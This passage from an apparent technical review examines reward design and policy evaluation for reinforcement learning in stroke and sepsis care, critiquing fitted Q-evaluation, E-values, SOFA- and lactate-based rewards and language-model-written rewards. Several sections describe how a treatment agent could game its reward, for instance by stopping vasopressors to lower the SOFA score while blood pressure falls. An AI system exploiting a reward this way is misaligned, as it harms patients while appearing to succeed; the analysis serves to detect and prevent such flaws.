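| Usual reward, three months | 44,894 | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| Usual reward with a penalty for early worsening | 44,894 | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Predicted outcome subtracted | 44,894 | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Predictions subtracted from both the outcome and the penalty | 44,894 | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year | 35,744 | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
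| Disability at one year, predicted outcome subtracted | 35,744 | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

The largest three-month gain, 0.0101, is only about 0.06 of a point on the Rankin scale, where one point is worth 0.167. Rhee takes one point as the smallest difference that matters to a patient.

The penalty for early worsening subtracts 0.2 from the reward if a patient's stroke severity score rises by at least four points within 72 hours. This is a very small-scale example of a dense reward, and it made the misleading result look much more convincing. Rhee's explanation is that severe strokes lead to both early worsening and later disability, so the penalty recorded the same prognosis a second time. That is plausible, and it counts against the idea that earlier feedback protects an agent from such patterns. However, the estimate rose by only 0.0032, which could easily be noise.

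### Fitted Q-evaluation in practice

The gains in the table come from fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which works backwards like Q-learning but keeps the policy fixed. With two decisions, the first model learns to predict the final reward from a patient's state at discharge and the drugs prescribed then. The method uses this model to predict each patient's reward under the drugs the policy would have prescribed at discharge. A second model learns to predict that value, plus any earlier reward, from the patient's state and drugs in the acute phase. The policy's score is the average predicted value of its acute-phase choices across all patients.

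A policy's value can also be estimated directly from the Q-values that the agent learned in training, which takes less computation than FQE. Across about 450 training runs, Rhee found that these direct estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as the FQE estimates. The direct estimates keep the upward bias that comes from picking the highest Q-values, while FQE avoids some of it by fitting new values for a policy that is already fixed.

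Rhee suggests that published gains of 10 to 32% might shrink to between 0.1 and 0.3% under FQE, but calls this speculative. This estimate doesn't apply to the three well-known papers Rhee reviews, including the AI Clinician paper, because none of their headline gains came from direct Q-values. According to Rhee's own checklist, two used weighted importance sampling (WIS) and the third used matching.

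WIS was not a realistic alternative in the stroke data. Although each record had only two decisions, the effective sample size for the policy trained on the usual reward was about 94 out of 44,894 patients, and the largest weight was close to a quadrillion.

The main evidence for FQE comes from *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021). Tang and Wiens trained 96 policies in a sepsis simulator, where they could calculate each policy's true value, and correlated the true ranking with the ranking from each evaluation method, with 1 being a perfect match. FQE reached 0.89 and WIS 0.74, while direct Q-values stayed below 0.3. A doubly robust method that combined FQE with WIS did worse than either, at 0.64.

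Tang and Wiens tested whether FQE ranks policies correctly, and deliberately did not report how far its estimates were from the true values. Their simulated patients had five variables and no missing data. In the main tests the recorded treatments were random, so the data included examples of every choice and had no confounding. When the recorded treatments came from a near-optimal policy, selection got slightly worse. These tests do not show that FQE can reliably measure a gain of 0.007 in records of real prescribing.

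### What the E-value measured

Epidemiologists use the *E-value* to judge how easily a hidden factor could explain a result. Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, describe it as the minimum strength of association that an unmeasured confounder would need with both the exposure and the outcome, given the measured factors, to explain the result completely. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

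E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In their example, people with low incomes had 1.27 times the risk of death, which gives an E-value of 1.86. A hidden factor could fully explain this higher risk only if it were associated with both low income and death by risk ratios of about 1.86 or more.

The stroke policy's gain of +0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which would normally mean that hardly any unmeasured factor could explain it. Yet most of the gain vanished after the subtraction. Rhee argues that the E-value covers only unmeasured factors, whereas severity was measured and affected the result through the reward. This is fair, since an E-value assumes that the analysis has already handled the measured factors properly.

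But Rhee calculated the E-value of 18.37 in an unusual way. E-values are normally calculated from a risk ratio, and a policy's gain is not one, so Rhee divided the gain by its standard error and used the exponential of the result, about 9.4, as the risk ratio. That number would grow with more data even if the gain stayed the same. It also depends on how many of the 15 test runs count as independent, and Rhee's alternatives give E-values of 18, 36 and 302 for the same gain.

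*Stable Marital Histories Predict Happiness and Health Across Educational Groups* gives the usual conversion for continuous outcomes: the risk ratio is about exp(0.91 × *d*), where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. Three-month disability had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, or 0.28 on the reward's scale, so *d* is about 0.036. The risk ratio is then about 1.03 and the E-value about 1.2, so even a weak hidden factor could produce the effect.

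Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard and probably produces E-values that are too high, but argues that lower values would only make the gains look less robust. That is true, but lower values would then have been a correct warning, whereas the paper presents the E-value as an example of false reassurance.

### Why the subtraction should change nothing

Suppose half of the patients are mildly ill and half are severely ill. Doctors give everyone drug A, and the mild patients end with an average score of 1.0 and the severe ones with 4.2. A new policy gives the severe patients drug B instead, and they end with an average of 4.0. The overall average is 2.6 under the doctors and 2.5 under the policy. If we subtract a predicted score of 1 from each mild patient's score and 4 from each severe patient's, the averages become 0.1 and 0, so the policy is still better by 0.1.

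This holds for any prediction based only on the patient's condition before treatment. Both policies start with the same patients, so the subtraction changes both true values by the same amount. It should not affect training either, because within each state it shifts the Q-values of all treatments equally, and CQL's penalty depends only on differences between them.

Rhee cites a known result about reward changes that leave the best policy the same, but writes that such guarantees "do not apply" when the reward contains a confounding pathway. A subtracted prediction that was fixed before treatment cancels arithmetically when policies are compared, whatever else the reward contains. If the estimated gain changes after the subtraction, either the estimate was wrong or the subtraction had some other effect.

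By the paper's formulas, the residualised reward in the three-month comparison also drops the extra penalty for death and the bonus for a good outcome. Moving a patient from a score of 2 to 1 is worth 0.267 under the usual reward, but 0.167 without the bonus. Saving a patient who would otherwise have died, and who ends at 5, is worth 0.467 with the penalty and 0.167 without it. If the whole gain of 0.0069 came from one of these two kinds of improvement, it would shrink to about 0.0043 in the first case and 0.0025 in the second, even with no confounding, and the observed 0.0033 lies between those values.

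The one-year comparison is cleaner. Its two formulas differ only in whether they subtract the average outcome or each patient's predicted outcome, and the estimated gain still fell by 0.0137. Another clean comparison concerns the penalty for early worsening. When Rhee subtracted the prediction from the final outcome but left the penalty alone, the policy appeared worse than the doctors, at −0.0065. Subtracting the predicted penalty as well brought the estimate back up to +0.0025. That is a rise of 0.0090 from a change that should have had no effect, and it went in the opposite direction. (Rhee gives a p-value of 0.279 for the rise, but the published confidence intervals imply at most about 0.06.)

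Rhee concludes that confounding in the final reward accounts for 218.6% of the fall from +0.0101 to +0.0025. A share that far above 100% is more likely a sign that the estimates are unstable.

Approximation error could explain the instability. The spread in outcomes is about 40 times the gain that Rhee was trying to measure, and most of it reflects how ill the patients were. *medR* describes a similar difficulty in intensive care, where a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very ill one may die despite good care. A slight error in the network's estimate of the effect of severity can easily create a difference of 0.01 between two policies. Subtracting the predicted outcome nearly halves the spread, which reduces the scope for such errors. If this explanation is right, the residualised estimates are better, but the problem is an imprecise model rather than a new kind of confounding.

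The other possible cause is missing information, since the prediction used 743 features and the state only 421. If doctors chose drugs partly based on features that predict the outcome but are missing from the state, the subtraction would remove a real bias. But this bias is ordinary confounding by indication, and adding the missing features to the state should also reduce it.

Rhee writes that the prediction model needed as much information as possible, while features that change over time and are easy to interpret took priority for the state. But 414 of the 421 state features barely change between the two decisions. The paper also doesn't test the 421 features in the prediction model or the 743 in the state, either of which would help to separate the two causes.

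To keep later information out of the state, Rhee removed stroke severity and disability at discharge, length of stay and place of discharge. For the prediction model, Rhee mentions removing only the six drug indicators, so the "baseline" prediction seems to use patients' disability at discharge. If a drug given in the acute phase reduced that disability, the model would predict a better outcome and the subtraction would remove part of the drug's benefit. Inoue and colleagues warn against adjusting for variables that the treatment affects.

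Rhee estimated that the subtraction might remove at most 27% of the real benefit. In one check, Rhee added known drug effects to simulated three-month scores and measured how much of them remained after the subtraction. Each effect was added directly to the final score, with disability at discharge left unchanged, so the check could not detect a benefit that had already appeared by discharge.

A separate analysis of statins gives some support to approximation error as the explanation. It compared predictions from two models, one fitted to patients who received a statin and the other to those who did not. The apparent benefit fell by 75%, from 0.0355 to 0.0088, after the subtraction. These models had 719 of the 743 features, so missing information can hardly explain the fall. But only 4,403 patients did not receive a statin, and a model trained on so few may not fully adjust for severity.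 The figures are also uncertain, because the larger benefit would be 0.21 points on the Rankin scale, while an appendix on subgroups gives an average of 0.006 points for what appears to be the same analysis.

### How firm the estimates are

The p-values come from 15 test runs, made by splitting the patients into five parts in three different ways. Each run trained on four parts and tested on the fifth, so any two training sets from the same split share three-quarters of their patients. Because of this overlap, the runs are not independent and the p-values are too low. Rhee mentions a correction by Nadeau and Bengio and says it raises the standard error by about 12%. But in its usual form for 15 runs, the correction replaces 1/15 in the variance with 1/15 + 1/4, which more than doubles the standard error. The p-value would then be about 0.3 for the usual reward, 0.09 for the one-year reward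 and 0.04 for the reward with the early penalty, so there may not have been much of a gain to explain.

Rhee had earlier tried five other unadjusted rewards on a larger set of patients, and the policies trained on them also showed no clear gain over doctors. If prognosis in the reward reliably made policies look better, some of these policies probably would have shown a gain, although most of their estimates were less precise.

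With both predictions subtracted, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.0024 to +0.0075. This includes the original +0.0069, so the results do not show that the gain is zero. If FQE is right, the interval rules out an average gain of more than about 0.045 points on the Rankin scale. Rhee describes the result as null but accepts that smaller effects remain possible.

Rhee is the paper's only author and works for JLK, a medical AI company. JLK has little to gain from a finding that an AI policy does not beat doctors, so the bigger concern is that nobody else has checked the analysis. The patient data are restricted, and Rhee had not yet released the code.

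The stroke records are also a very limited test of sequential decision-making. Seven state features change between the two decisions. Six record which drugs the patient received, and the seventh is the severity score at 24 hours, which is missing for most patients. A sepsis record has about 14 decisions, with new measurements throughout. Errors in judging severity could build up over a stay, but the agent also gets more information about how ill the patient is, so the distortion could be larger or smaller than in stroke care.

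### The same test on 90-day mortality in sepsis

In sepsis, researchers could use measurements taken before the first treatment decision to predict each patient's chance of surviving 90 days, then subtract the expected reward from the actual reward. Under the AI Clinician's reward of +100 or −100, a patient with an 80% chance of survival has an expected reward of 60, so the residualised reward would be +40 if the patient lives and −160 if the patient dies. For a patient with a 30% chance, it would be +140 or −60. Researchers should subtract the expected reward at the first window, because sepsis stays vary in length and the reward is discounted, so subtracting it at the last window could favour shorter or longer stays.

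They could run the test twice, first with a prediction based only on features in the state, then with one based on everything known at the start. If the first prediction changed the FQE estimate, approximation error would be the likely cause. Any further change with the second would suggest that the state leaves out something important.

The test would be even more useful for WIS, and might help settle the dispute over the AI Clinician's score. Suppose the patients who carried most of the weight had an average predicted survival of 96%, compared with 84% for the whole group. Without discounting, their expected reward would be 92 instead of 68, so the subtraction would take 24 points off the AI policy's lead of 27.6 over clinicians. If the weights had properly balanced mild and severe patients, it would take off almost nothing.

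No published sepsis study seems to have tested a reward that subtracts the risk a patient had at the start. Tan and colleagues compared rewards based on mortality, organ failure and NEWS2, an early-warning score built from vital signs, while keeping the algorithm and network the same. Their set-up would suit this test, but none of their rewards subtracts the starting risk.

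## Dense sepsis rewards built from organ scores, lactate and blood pressure

Sepsis researchers who distrust a reward based only on survival have usually kept the survival reward and added points for changes in measurements that doctors watch during a stay. Each measurement needs a weight, and the weights determine how many extra deaths better measurements can offset in the agent's total reward.

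### The formulas and their exchange rates

Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, based their reward on the SOFA score and on lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. From one four-hour window to the next, the agent receives

r = −0.025 × U − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

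U is 1 if the SOFA score is above zero and has not changed, and 0 otherwise. The function tanh flattens out for large values, so a change in lactate can move the reward by at most 2 points. At the end, the agent gets +15 if the patient survived the stay in intensive care and −15 if not.

In Raghu and colleagues' reward, a two-point fall in SOFA earns 0.25. A 1 mmol/L fall in lactate earns about 1.52, or slightly less if the SOFA score stays the same. SOFA would have to fall by about 12 points, half its range, to earn as much. Raghu and colleagues tried several sets of constants and wanted to keep the small rewards from outweighing the final one, but they don't explain why lactate should count for so much more than organ failure.

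The tanh function also makes the reward depend on how quickly lactate changes. If lactate falls from 6 to 2 over four windows, one unit at a time, the agent earns 6.1 points. If the same fall takes two windows, the agent earns only 3.9. One percentage point of survival is worth 0.3 points on this scale, so a treatment that clears lactate in eight hours would have to save about seven more patients in a hundred to score as well as one that takes 16 hours. The function also penalizes sudden deterioration too lightly. If lactate jumps by three units in one window and then falls by one unit in each of the next three, the agent gains 2.6 points, although the patient's lactate is back where it started. This incentive follows directly from the formula, but nobody has shown that an agent learned to exploit it.

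Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let a neural network combine the measurements. The network predicts the probability of death, *f*, from a patient's current observations. The reward is the fall in the log-odds of death from one window to the next:

r = log[f / (1 − f)] − log[f′ / (1 − f′)]

where f′ is the prediction in the next window. (The published formula has an extra factor of f′, apparently a misprint.) If the predicted risk falls from 40% to 25%, the agent earns 0.69. If it falls from 10% to 5%, the agent earns 0.75, although the second improvement would save only a third as many lives.

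Peng and colleagues chose log-odds because the predicted probabilities varied little, but this choice can favor a treatment that raises the average risk of death. Suppose a patient has a 20% risk of death. One treatment leaves the risk unchanged and earns zero reward. Another lowers the risk to 2% in half of such patients and raises it to 60% in the other half. The average risk rises to 31%, but the average reward is +0.36. A reward based on the change in probability would average −0.11, which correctly ranks the second treatment below the first.

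The scores that Peng and colleagues report are also hard to interpret. The clinicians' policy scored 3.76, and the best learned policy scored 5.72. The rewards in a stay add up to roughly the total fall in the predicted log-odds of death, so the clinicians' score would mean that the average patient's predicted odds of death fell about 40-fold, for example from a 50% risk to a 2% risk. The learned policy's score would mean a 300-fold fall. Changes this large would require very confident predictions from a network that classified only 73.1% of test cases correctly.

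Blood pressure is a simpler target. In *Analysis of Reward Formulation Based on Mean Arterial Pressure in Reinforcement Learning* (Drudi, Mollura and Barbieri, 2023), the agent receives +100 for survival and −100 for death, as in the AI Clinician. In each time window, it also loses one point for every mmHg that mean pressure is below 65. A window at 60 mmHg therefore reduces the reward by 5 points, the same as lowering the probability of survival by 2.5 percentage points, and ten such windows are equivalent to lowering it by 25 percentage points.

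Hand-made rewards of this kind were still in use in 2026. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* used them, and Tan and colleagues compared a newer method against them.

### When stopping a drug improves the score

The SOFA score partly measures treatment. In the original 1996 version, the one meant here, blood pressure determines the circulation points only while a patient receives no drug to support it. A mean pressure of at least 70 mmHg scores 0, and a lower pressure scores 1. A patient on norepinephrine, the standard vasopressor, scores 3 at doses up to 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and 4 at higher doses, whatever the pressure. SOFA-2, a 2025 revision, changed the dose limits but still counts the dose.

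Doctors use the score to describe how ill someone is, so it makes sense for a patient who needs a lot of norepinephrine to score as very ill. But when the score is used as a reward, the agent earns points for stopping the drug. The table applies the formula of Raghu and colleagues to two invented patients, assuming lactate and the other five organ scores stay the same.

| Patient | Decision | Pressure afterwards | Circulation score | Reward |
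|---|---|---|---|---|
| On norepinephrine at 0.15, pressure 62 | Continue | 62 | 4 to 4 | −0.025 |
| On norepinephrine at 0.15, pressure 62 | Stop | 55 | 4 to 1 | +0.375 |
| No drug, pressure 55 | Start at 0.15 | 75 | 1 to 4 | −0.375 |
| No drug, pressure 55 | Do nothing | 55 | 1 to 1 | −0.025 |

In both patients, the decision that leaves the pressure at 55 gets the better immediate reward. The agent's own action changes the score, so it can earn these points without misleading anyone or finding a gap in the data.

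The effect is smaller over a whole stay. Starting the drug raises the SOFA score by as much as stopping it later lowers it, so an agent cannot gain by switching it on and off. (The small penalty for an unchanged SOFA score slightly favours a fluctuating score over a steady one.) The agent can still gain reward with patients who are already on the drug when their record begins, and it loses reward with those who still need it when the record ends. Because a record covers only about three days, both cases are likely to be common among the sickest patients.

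The other parts of the reward limit the damage too. Stopping the drug instead of continuing it earns an extra 0.4 points, which is worth about 1.3 percentage points of survival. A 0.2-unit rise in lactate would cancel that gain. But staff do not repeat the lactate blood test in every window, and researchers often carry the last result forward. If nobody measures lactate after the drug stops, the agent keeps the 0.4 points until the next test.

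Researchers could avoid the problem by leaving the cardiovascular component out of the SOFA score, or by scoring blood pressure and vasopressor dose separately. Calculating SOFA from the worst values of the previous 24 hours, as doctors usually do, would only delay the reward for stopping the vasopressor.

### Predictions that assume the clinicians' care

A trained predictor of death learns which measurements matter from patient outcomes, which may avoid these problems. However, Riachi and colleagues object that its predictions depend on how clinicians treated the patients in the records. The same measurements could indicate a different risk under another treatment policy.

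Suppose patients with a sudden drop in blood pressure have a 15% risk of death because doctors almost always respond within minutes. If an agent would leave such a patient untreated, the true risk might be 50%, but the predictor still gives 15%, so the agent loses too few points for letting the pressure drop. The prediction would be fair if clinicians took over after one decision by the agent, but when the agent makes all the later decisions too, the error grows as its policy departs further from the clinicians' practice.

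The predictor may also learn to associate treatment with severe illness. Peng and colleagues include the vasopressor dose and the SOFA score in their patient measurements. If the network uses either to predict death, stopping the drug can lower the predicted risk without helping the patient. The reward itself is then confounded by indication, and giving it more often would only repeat the error.

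Liu and colleagues also used predicted death in their 2021 study of uncertainty, but kept a final reward of +1 for discharge and −1 for death. In each time window, the agent's reward was the fall in the predicted probability of death. The predictor identified who would die better than SOFA did, with an area under the curve of 0.85 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It relied most on a coma scale, two blood markers of kidney and liver function, and lactate. The final reward limits the harm from a wrong prediction, because the agent still learns which patients died. However, a predictor can rank patients well by risk without showing what would happen if their treatment changed.

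### What changing the reward did to the policies

The most direct comparison of dense and sparse rewards in sepsis is *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (Lu, Shahn and colleagues). The team trained agents on 7,956 patients from MIMIC-III, using one-hour windows and the same 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses as earlier studies. They compared a dense reward, the change in the log-odds of death within 30 days, as in Peng and colleagues' work, with rewards that depend on survival to one year and the SOFA score at the end of the stay. They trained each agent five times from different random starting points.

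Policies trained on long-term rewards chose high fluid doses more often. In one version, the agent gave the maximum dose 40% of the time, compared with 13% under the dense reward and 10% for clinicians. These policies also varied more between random starts. This difference is some of the best evidence that a dense reward makes learning more stable. The team compared how often policies chose each treatment and did not estimate survival, so the results don't show that patients would do better.

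The long-term reward, as printed, can also be higher for a patient who dies than for one who survives. A patient who survives a year gets log(1 + (24 − SOFA)/C), where C sets how much the final SOFA score matters. A patient who dies earlier gets log(1 + the fraction of the year survived). At C = 100, the setting that led to the maximum fluid dose 40% of the time, even a survivor with a perfect SOFA score gets only 0.22, while a patient who dies after six months gets 0.41. If the team used this formula, the C = 100 policy is evidence against a badly designed sparse reward, not against sparse rewards in general. Fluid use was also high at the other settings, so the error may not explain the whole difference.

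The dense reward did not produce a sensible policy either. Its agent gave vasopressors in 60% of windows, while clinicians gave them in 16%. The dense-reward agents were five to seven times as likely as doctors to give vasopressors to patients with a SOFA score below 5, but they rarely chose the maximum doses that doctors commonly used for the sickest patients. Lu and colleagues suggest that the agents may not have accounted properly for severity or for confounding by indication. The misaligned records described earlier are an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had moved measurements taken after a treatment into the next window.

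Removing past treatments from the patient's state had an even stronger effect. The agent then recommended a vasopressor in every window, even with the dense reward for short-term improvement. Lu and colleagues argue that without this history, the agent cannot account for the accumulated harm from earlier doses. Doctors also tend to give less treatment to patients who have already had a lot, and those patients often do badly, so further treatment looks better than it is. Even with the history included, the share of windows with no vasopressor recommended ranged from 27% to 48% between random starts, though the policies had similar estimated values.

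Raghu and colleagues had seen the same problem with their SOFA and lactate reward. Their agent recommended less treatment than doctors gave to the sickest patients, those with SOFA scores above 15. The researchers attributed this to the small number of such patients and advised against relying on the model for them. Riachi and colleagues instead attribute it to the lack of untreated severe cases in the records, which also misled the agent that Gottesman and colleagues trained on survival alone. The problem therefore seems to occur with both dense and survival-only rewards.

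In Liu and colleagues' study, adding a dense reward based on the change in predicted risk brought the policy somewhat closer to clinical practice. The share of clinicians' treatments that the program rejected fell from 69.9% to 64.0%, and average recommended fluid fell from 485 to 419 millilitres per four hours. Liu and colleagues think the added reward resembles what doctors are trying to achieve from hour to hour. This is plausible, but a policy closer to the doctors' isn't necessarily better for patients.

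Drudi and colleagues make the strongest claim for a physiological reward. They trained two policies on 20,496 stays with a method much like the AI Clinician's, changing only the reward. The 95% lower confidence bound on the policy's value was 86.01 when the reward was based on survival alone and 88.64 when it also included a blood pressure penalty. They conclude that more frequent feedback helped the agent learn a better policy.

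These two numbers are suspicious because they match, to two decimals, the value of certain survival under a discount factor of 0.99, which is 86.01 after 15 steps and 88.64 after 12. Drudi and colleagues do not give their discount factor, but even one match this close would happen by chance only about once in 90 times. The likely explanation is that one or a few surviving patients carried almost all the weight in each estimate, as the AI Clinician's quartiles also suggest. If so, the pressure reward's estimate is higher only because the patients who dominated it had records three windows shorter than those who dominated the other estimate.

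The argument that dense rewards help by giving more frequent feedback does not fit this method either. Policy iteration calculates values from the whole transition table, so a late reward is no harder to trace back than an early one. The survival policy was already the best that the table allowed for discounted survival, so a blood pressure penalty could only leave it unchanged or move it towards a different goal. A different goal could still help by accident if the table was wrong, but showing this would take better evidence than these scores.

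The changes in treatment are more informative because they don't depend on the weighted estimates. The table shows what the two policies chose for patients with low blood pressure.

| Choice for patients with low pressure | Survival reward | Pressure penalty added |
|---|---|---|
| No fluid | 5.5% | 27.8% |
| Vasopressor dose of 0.08 to 0.20 | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Vasopressor dose of 0.20 to 0.45 | 12.6% | 23% |
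| Vasopressor dose above 0.45 | 8.6% | 13.7% |

With a penalty for low blood pressure, the agent chose one of the two highest vasopressor levels 37% of the time, up from 21% without it. Clinicians gave these patients no vasopressor 67.3% of the time. Drudi and colleagues interpret the shift as a sign that aggressive doses may be desirable, because the policy that used them scored higher. Vasopressors raise blood pressure, so a simpler explanation is that the agent chose higher doses to avoid the penalty.

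*Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, 2019) shows that a dense reward does not prevent misleading evaluations. It used the 2017 SOFA and lactate reward throughout and compared 15 combinations of learning method and patient state. A policy of never giving either drug scored 10.7 under a weighted matching method, compared with 9.82 for clinicians, and 10.5 under a doubly robust method, slightly more than any learned policy. The estimates were very noisy, so these rankings mean little, but the absurd policy that had scored well under a survival reward did so again under a dense one. Raghu attributes this to the familiar bias towards healthier, untreated patients.

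Raghu therefore also compared how the policies treated patients, using a distance that is 0 when two policies always make the same choice and 1 when they never do. For the sickest patients, two of the best learned policies were 0.78 and 0.81 away from the clinicians, and a policy of never treating was 0.79 away. Although the reward included organ failure in every window, the agents' choices for these patients were about as far from the clinicians' as giving no drugs at all.

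The choice of reward can also change whether a policy appears to reduce or increase deaths. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment with deep reinforcement learning* reports estimated mortality for policies trained with seven reward definitions. The estimates range from 11.3% to 17.2%, compared with 14.5% for clinicians. The margins of error are at most 0.6 percentage points, which greatly understates the uncertainty for anyone who doesn't know which reward is right.

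### Better blood pressure and worse survival

Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI Clinician's survival reward hid the connection between vasopressors and blood pressure. Their criticism is reasonable, because the effect of a single dose is much easier to detect in blood pressure than in survival.

An agent can learn that blood pressure matters without being rewarded for it. If patients with low pressure die more often, the states with low pressure will have low values. A drug that moves patients into better states then gets credit in the backward calculation, provided that the states separate low pressure from normal pressure and the records put events in the right order. Where the AI Clinician failed to learn this connection, the cause could as easily be a poor state representation or coarse time windows as the reward.

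In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues defended the survival reward by pointing out that treatment can improve a patient's measurements and still make death more likely. They cited research on blood pressure targets, starch-based fluids and the volume of air that ventilators deliver. Large randomised trials in these three areas support their point to different degrees.

The French SEPSISPAM trial (2014) assigned 776 patients with septic shock to a mean pressure of either 80 to 85 or 65 to 70. After 28 days, 36.6% of the higher-target group and 34.0% of the lower-target group had died, a difference that could easily be chance. The higher target also caused more cases of irregular heartbeat, though it reduced the need for dialysis in patients with long-standing high blood pressure. In the British 65 Trial (2020), 2,600 older patients with low pressure received either usual care or a lower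 target of 60 to 65, which meant less vasopressor. Mortality at 90 days was 41.0% with the lower target and 43.8% with usual care, again not a clear difference. The trials show that a large increase in pressure can bring no visible gain in survival, though they don't show that higher targets kill people. Drudi and colleagues' reward would still penalise the lower target in the 65 Trial.

Starch-based fluids stay in the blood vessels longer than salt solutions, so doctors hoped to restore the circulation with a smaller volume. In the Scandinavian 6S trial (2012), 51% of sepsis patients who received starch died within 90 days, compared with 43% of those who received a salt solution. An agent rewarded for a quick improvement in circulation could have favoured the more dangerous fluid.

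The American ARDS Network's ventilator trial, reported in 2000, is a clearer example. It randomised 861 patients with severe lung injury to receive either large or smaller breaths. Oxygen levels were better at first with large breaths, but 39.8% of those patients died, compared with 31.0% of those given smaller breaths. An agent rewarded for the early rise in oxygen would have learned to prefer the worse treatment, even from randomised data.

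The closest example to the sepsis rewards is 546C88, a drug that blocks the production of nitric oxide, which widens the blood vessels in septic shock. The drug raised blood pressure and allowed doctors to reduce other vasopressors. A trial in 797 patients, published in 2004, ended early because more patients were dying on the drug. After 28 days, 59% had died, compared with 49% on placebo. The 1996 SOFA score counts norepinephrine but not 546C88, so replacing norepinephrine with 546C88 could have improved the score as well as the blood pressure.

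No agent in these studies can prescribe 546C88, and norepinephrine may not do comparable harm at the doses the agents recommend. The trial shows that a rise in blood pressure does not prove that a drug helps, but it does not show that blood pressure is useless as a signal. Very low pressure is dangerous, and doctors are right to treat it.

In their 2019 guidelines, which Singh and colleagues cite in support of dense rewards, Gottesman and colleagues take a position between the two sides. They mention stable vital signs as well as survival among the goals a reward could represent, and want clinicians to help choose the reward. But they point out that short-term goals are hard to define in sepsis because the ideal treatment targets "remain elusive". Their warning about vasopressor overdoses concerns an agent rewarded *only* for blood pressure, so it does not rule out adding a pressure term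 to a survival reward.

Whether the survival reward protects patients depends on how the reward terms are weighted. Suppose a drug causes ten extra deaths per hundred patients, as 546C88 did, but raises mean blood pressure from 60 to 65 mmHg. Under Drudi and colleagues' reward, the extra deaths lower the total by an average of 20 points per patient. Each four-hour window of higher pressure adds 5 points, so the drug makes up the loss in 16 hours. Under Raghu and colleagues' reward, the deaths lower the total by an average of 3 points. An improvement in SOFA alone would offset that only if the score fell from 24 to 0, but a fall in lactate of one unit in each of two windows would also be enough.

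## Two rewards designed with language models in 2026

Researchers choose the relative weights of the terms in hand-made rewards largely by judgement, and few papers explain the choice. Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup, in *Reward the Reward Designer*, call reward design the bottleneck for reinforcement learning on clinical data. Two papers from 2026 use a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, for part of this work. In *medR* (February), the model writes the reward as computer code. Tan and colleagues (April) use a model to grade hospital discharge summaries and then train a reward to match the grades. Mengling Feng of the National University of Singapore is the last author of both.

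Both rewards are dense, but the first adds up to a judgement of the patient's final recorded condition minus a penalty for treatment, and the second reintroduces survival through the grades.

### A reward written as code

The *medR* team worked on three problems: fluids and vasopressors for 7,501 sepsis patients, ventilator settings for 2,168 patients, and the intensity of dialysis for 857. For each, they gave a language model summary statistics on every measurement, including how often it was missing and how it correlated with death and with treatment. The model picked the most important measurements. The team repeated this several times, kept the measurements picked at least 60% of the time, and had clinicians check the list. For sepsis, the list was the SOFA score, lactate, base excess (a measure of acid in the blood), urine output, mean blood pressure and heart rate.

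To prevent reward hacking, the prompt instructed the model to leave out measurements that directly reflect treatment. The lists for all three problems still included the SOFA score, even though its circulation points depend on the vasopressor dose.

The model then wrote a *potential function*, Φ, which scores how good a patient's state is. The agent's reward at each one-hour step is

r = 0.99 × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) − cost of treatment

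Φ rises as measurements approach healthy values. It falls as those measurements age, because a normal heart rate from 12 hours ago is weak evidence of the patient's condition now. It also falls as the stay goes on, which is meant to discourage long stays. The penalty grows with the dose.

The model produced 20 candidate rewards for each problem. The team could not test them on patients, so it used the clinicians' records to rank them by three correlations. A good reward should be higher in stays that ended well, in stays with fresh measurements, and in stays where patients improved with little treatment. The team kept the candidate that best balanced the three correlations.

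The first of these measures gives a stay one point for survival, plus the fraction of hours in which the SOFA score was less than two points away from its value at admission. The text describes this as a check for rising scores, but in the printed formula a fall of two or more points lowers the result just as a rise does. A patient who recovers quickly from a SOFA score of 12 to 4 and survives gets little more than the 1 point given to a patient who stays at 12 and dies. If the team used the formula as printed, they selected partly for rewards that favour patients whose scores don't change.

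### Why the payments cancel

Suppose a patient's potential goes from 0.3 to 0.5, then 0.4, then 0.8. Leaving out treatment costs, the first step pays 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.3. The second pays 0.99 × 0.4 − 0.5, and because it comes one step later, it counts for 0.99 as much. The +0.99 × 0.5 from the first step and the −0.99 × 0.5 from the second cancel exactly. The 0.4 cancels in the same way, so only the two ends are left. For a stay of T steps with a discount factor γ, the total is

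Σ γᵗ × [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In the example this is 0.99³ × 0.8 − 0.3, or about 0.48. The dip in the middle makes no difference.

This protects against one kind of gaming. An agent can't earn extra reward by making a patient worse and then better, because the loss and the gain cancel. Raghu and colleagues' lactate term lacks this protection, since a sudden jump in lactate followed by a slow fall gives the agent a net gain in reward.

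The formula also removes the reward for keeping a patient in the same state. If the reward were the score itself, holding a state scored 0.6 for ten steps would give a total of about 5.7. Rewarding the change gives about −0.06, because each step subtracts 1% of the score. A negative score makes waiting slightly rewarding again. If a designer uses minus the degree of organ failure as the potential and the patient stays at −0.6, ten steps of waiting give about +0.06. The *medR* rewards avoid this by keeping the potential between 0 and 1.

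The paper also claims that the shrinking potential forces the agent to stabilise patients early, but the sum shows that this is wrong for stays of equal length. If the deductions for treatment are the same, the agent earns the same total for a patient who recovers in hour 5 and stays well until hour 72 as for one who is in shock for 71 hours and recovers in the last. Early recovery raises the total only if it shortens the record or reduces the deductions for treatment.

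### Adding a potential to a survival reward

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding such a term to an existing reward leaves the best policy unchanged. If the potential counts as zero once the stay has ended, the final term of the sum disappears, leaving only −Φ(s₀). This is the same for every policy because they all start with the same patients.

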